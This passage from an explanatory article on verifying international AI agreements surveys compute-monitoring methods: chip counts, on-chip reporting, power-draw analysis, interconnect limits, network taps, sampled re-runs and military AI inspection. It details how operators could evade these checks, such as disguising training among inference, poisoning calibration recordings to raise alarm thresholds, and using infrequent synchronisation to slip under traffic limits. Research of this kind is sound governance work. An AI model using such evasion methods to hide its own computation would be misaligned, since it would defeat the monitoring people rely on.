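|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site inspections | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | The layout and security of the site | Usable now, if the host grants access |
| On-chip reporting | A chip's location, or the work it did | Little if secure; models and data if somebody breaks in | Basic features exist, but probably could not withstand a hostile state |
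| Network taps | Traffic that declared work does not explain | Models and customer data, unless inspectors receive only coded fingerprints | Early prototypes |
| Power sensors | Work that differs from the declaration | Possibly details of a model's design | Tested on single chips |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Code, data and models, unless a sealed facility does the work | Works in tests on matching chips; rivals have no facility they both trust |
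| Limits on traffic between chips | Large training runs | The amount of traffic, but not its content | Small prototype |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that employees know about | Anything an employee discloses | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Anything an agency can steal | In use, but hard for other states to check |

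On-chip reporting would give the most detail if it were secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have run a small demonstration of confidential testing. Each party could examine the program before it ran on protected hardware. Lawfare argues that such a program is safer than a human inspector, who remembers what they see, because programmers can make it keep only the result. The parties still had to trust the chip, which is easier for a British agency and a friendly company than for the United States and China.

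### Measuring a chip's power

An inspector who distrusts a chip can measure it from outside. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Using only the current, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power draw drops briefly when it periodically updates the model.

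Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise on software that had learned only from the others. The software caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises, but only 48–88% of the training hidden by the fourth, which scatters small updates among ordinary use. Adding a rule that looked for the power drop raised this to at least 98%. They added the rule to counter that disguise, so its success is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has tried.

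*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that compares new activity with recordings of permitted work only and flags everything that looks different. The method caught all 188 hidden bursts of training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Its weak point is the original recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the calibration recordings would exceed it. If an operator secretly trains a model during about 5% of those recordings, the threshold rises to the level that training produces. In the test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 honest ones completely hid the disguised training that was hardest to detect, and honest work set off no alarms. Kimpson compares this to the problem of authenticating a reference warhead. The test also used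 only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), while frontier training uses many chips at once.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much work a chip did. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 operations, each of which could legitimately use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. The inspector must accept a total of up to 1,000 units. If the operator uses only 800 units for the declared work, it has 200 left for hidden operations. If each of those uses 0.5 units, it can run 400 of them without raising suspicion.

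In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured energy ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule that matched the expected energy hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. The worst-case limit fell to about 6% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

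### Watching the network

Machines training a large model together must constantly exchange updates, but machines running copies of a finished model exchange little data. An inspector could therefore restrict training, while still allowing finished models to run, by limiting the traffic between machines without reading it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two machines with two A100 chips each. Training averaged 2–3 gigabytes of traffic a second. Text, image and video generation stayed below one megabyte a second, although loading a model at the start briefly exceeded that limit.

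Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method that synchronises the machines only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, this would reduce the sending time from about 116 days to about 28 hours. They conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts at evasion, but that better training methods could weaken it further. In their prototype, the operator's own machines reported the traffic, so a real system would need an independent meter.

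Network taps would examine what the messages contain. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The tap turns each message into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message, and sends the inspector only the hashes.
2. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving.
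3. The operator stores the original messages.
4. The inspector later chooses some hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching messages into a sealed facility. The facility re-runs the work and reports whether it matches and follows the rules.

Each side can check the other's processor with its own equipment, so they do not need one that they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method could rule out hidden circuits planted by a capable state. They have published only a design so far, but they estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design would stop an operator from sending out the results of secret work through the cables, but not from doing the work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that other groups built physical taps in 2025 and 2026.

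### Re-running a random sample

Re-running a job is a reliable check only if honest work gives the same result each time. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), outputs always matched on the same type of chip but never between Nvidia's A100 and its newer H100, because the two chips round numbers differently. An inspector therefore needs the operator's type of chip, possibly from a supplier it distrusts, or a way to emulate it. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces AI chips' calculations on an ordinary processor. This could be expensive on a large scale, as an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead of emulating an AI chip at around 10,000 times.

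Inspectors can keep the cost down by checking only a random sample. If a fraction *f* of declared jobs break the rules, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of jobs break the rules, 30 checks have a 79% chance of finding at least one violation, and 59 checks have a 95% chance. The number of checks needed barely depends on how many jobs a data centre runs. Rarer violations require many more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

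The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they sample. If they recognise only half, 30 checks find a violation 53% of the time, and they need 119 checks to reach 95%. If they sample jobs, a forbidden training run might be only one among 100,000, and 59 checks would have a 0.06% chance of including it. Inspectors could improve their chances by sampling hours of chip time instead, because a large run uses many hours.

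More checks also produce more false accusations. If technical faults cause 1% of honest jobs to fail to match, 59 checks of a fully compliant operator will produce at least one mismatch about 45% of the time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya worries that a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, while an inspector who treats every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps for investigating mismatches, each requiring more disclosure than the last.

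Sampling declared jobs does not reveal undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider these sites the weakest part of current proposals. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The paper cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the number of unlocated chips from growing, but would not locate those already sold.

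### Physical access in place of missing devices

Most of the technical tools that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of further research. They are still hopeful, because inspectors with more physical access can often do without a device that does not exist yet. Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count chips, watch the doors and look for unexpected cables without waiting for secure chips to be developed. If inspectors cannot tell what the machines are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch the machines off and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. A chip without power reveals very little about its earlier work, but the operator cannot use it.

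The devices still require access, which again risks exposing secrets. Cankaya's system relies on cameras, inspections and perhaps guards to stop anyone from adding a cable or replacing a tap. A government that refuses all foreign inspectors is therefore unlikely to accept the equipment, but where inspectors are allowed, the equipment could reduce how much they need to see.

### Why military AI is harder to check

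These tools work best on large computing projects. A model that recognises tanks in a drone's camera images can run on a small chip in the drone. A laboratory can train it with far fewer than the thousands of chips that the six layers cover, so counting chips in large data centres would not reveal it.

Inspecting the weapon would not help much either, since autonomy is not visible from the outside. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that after inspectors left, a state could update the software across its whole arsenal far more easily than it could build new missiles. Continuous monitoring could detect a change, but the state would have to let a rival's equipment monitor its weapons, possibly in wartime.

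Inspectors would also have to judge what the software might do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour, and methods for examining a model's internals are not yet good enough to convince experts generally. Inspectors could use a hash to prove that a drone still carries the approved program, but they would need another way to tell whether that program would fire on a civilian car that looks like a military one.

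CNAS suggests limiting things that outsiders can see. For example, states could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry, as the INF Treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. This would be much easier to verify, but armies would also have to give up drones flown by people, which few would do after seeing the war in Ukraine. States could also agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, since other crews would notice a violation. Neither approach would work for software inside a command post. If that software runs in a large data centre, inspectors could in principle use taps and sampled re-runs, but the army would have to trust the sealed facility with its targeting records.
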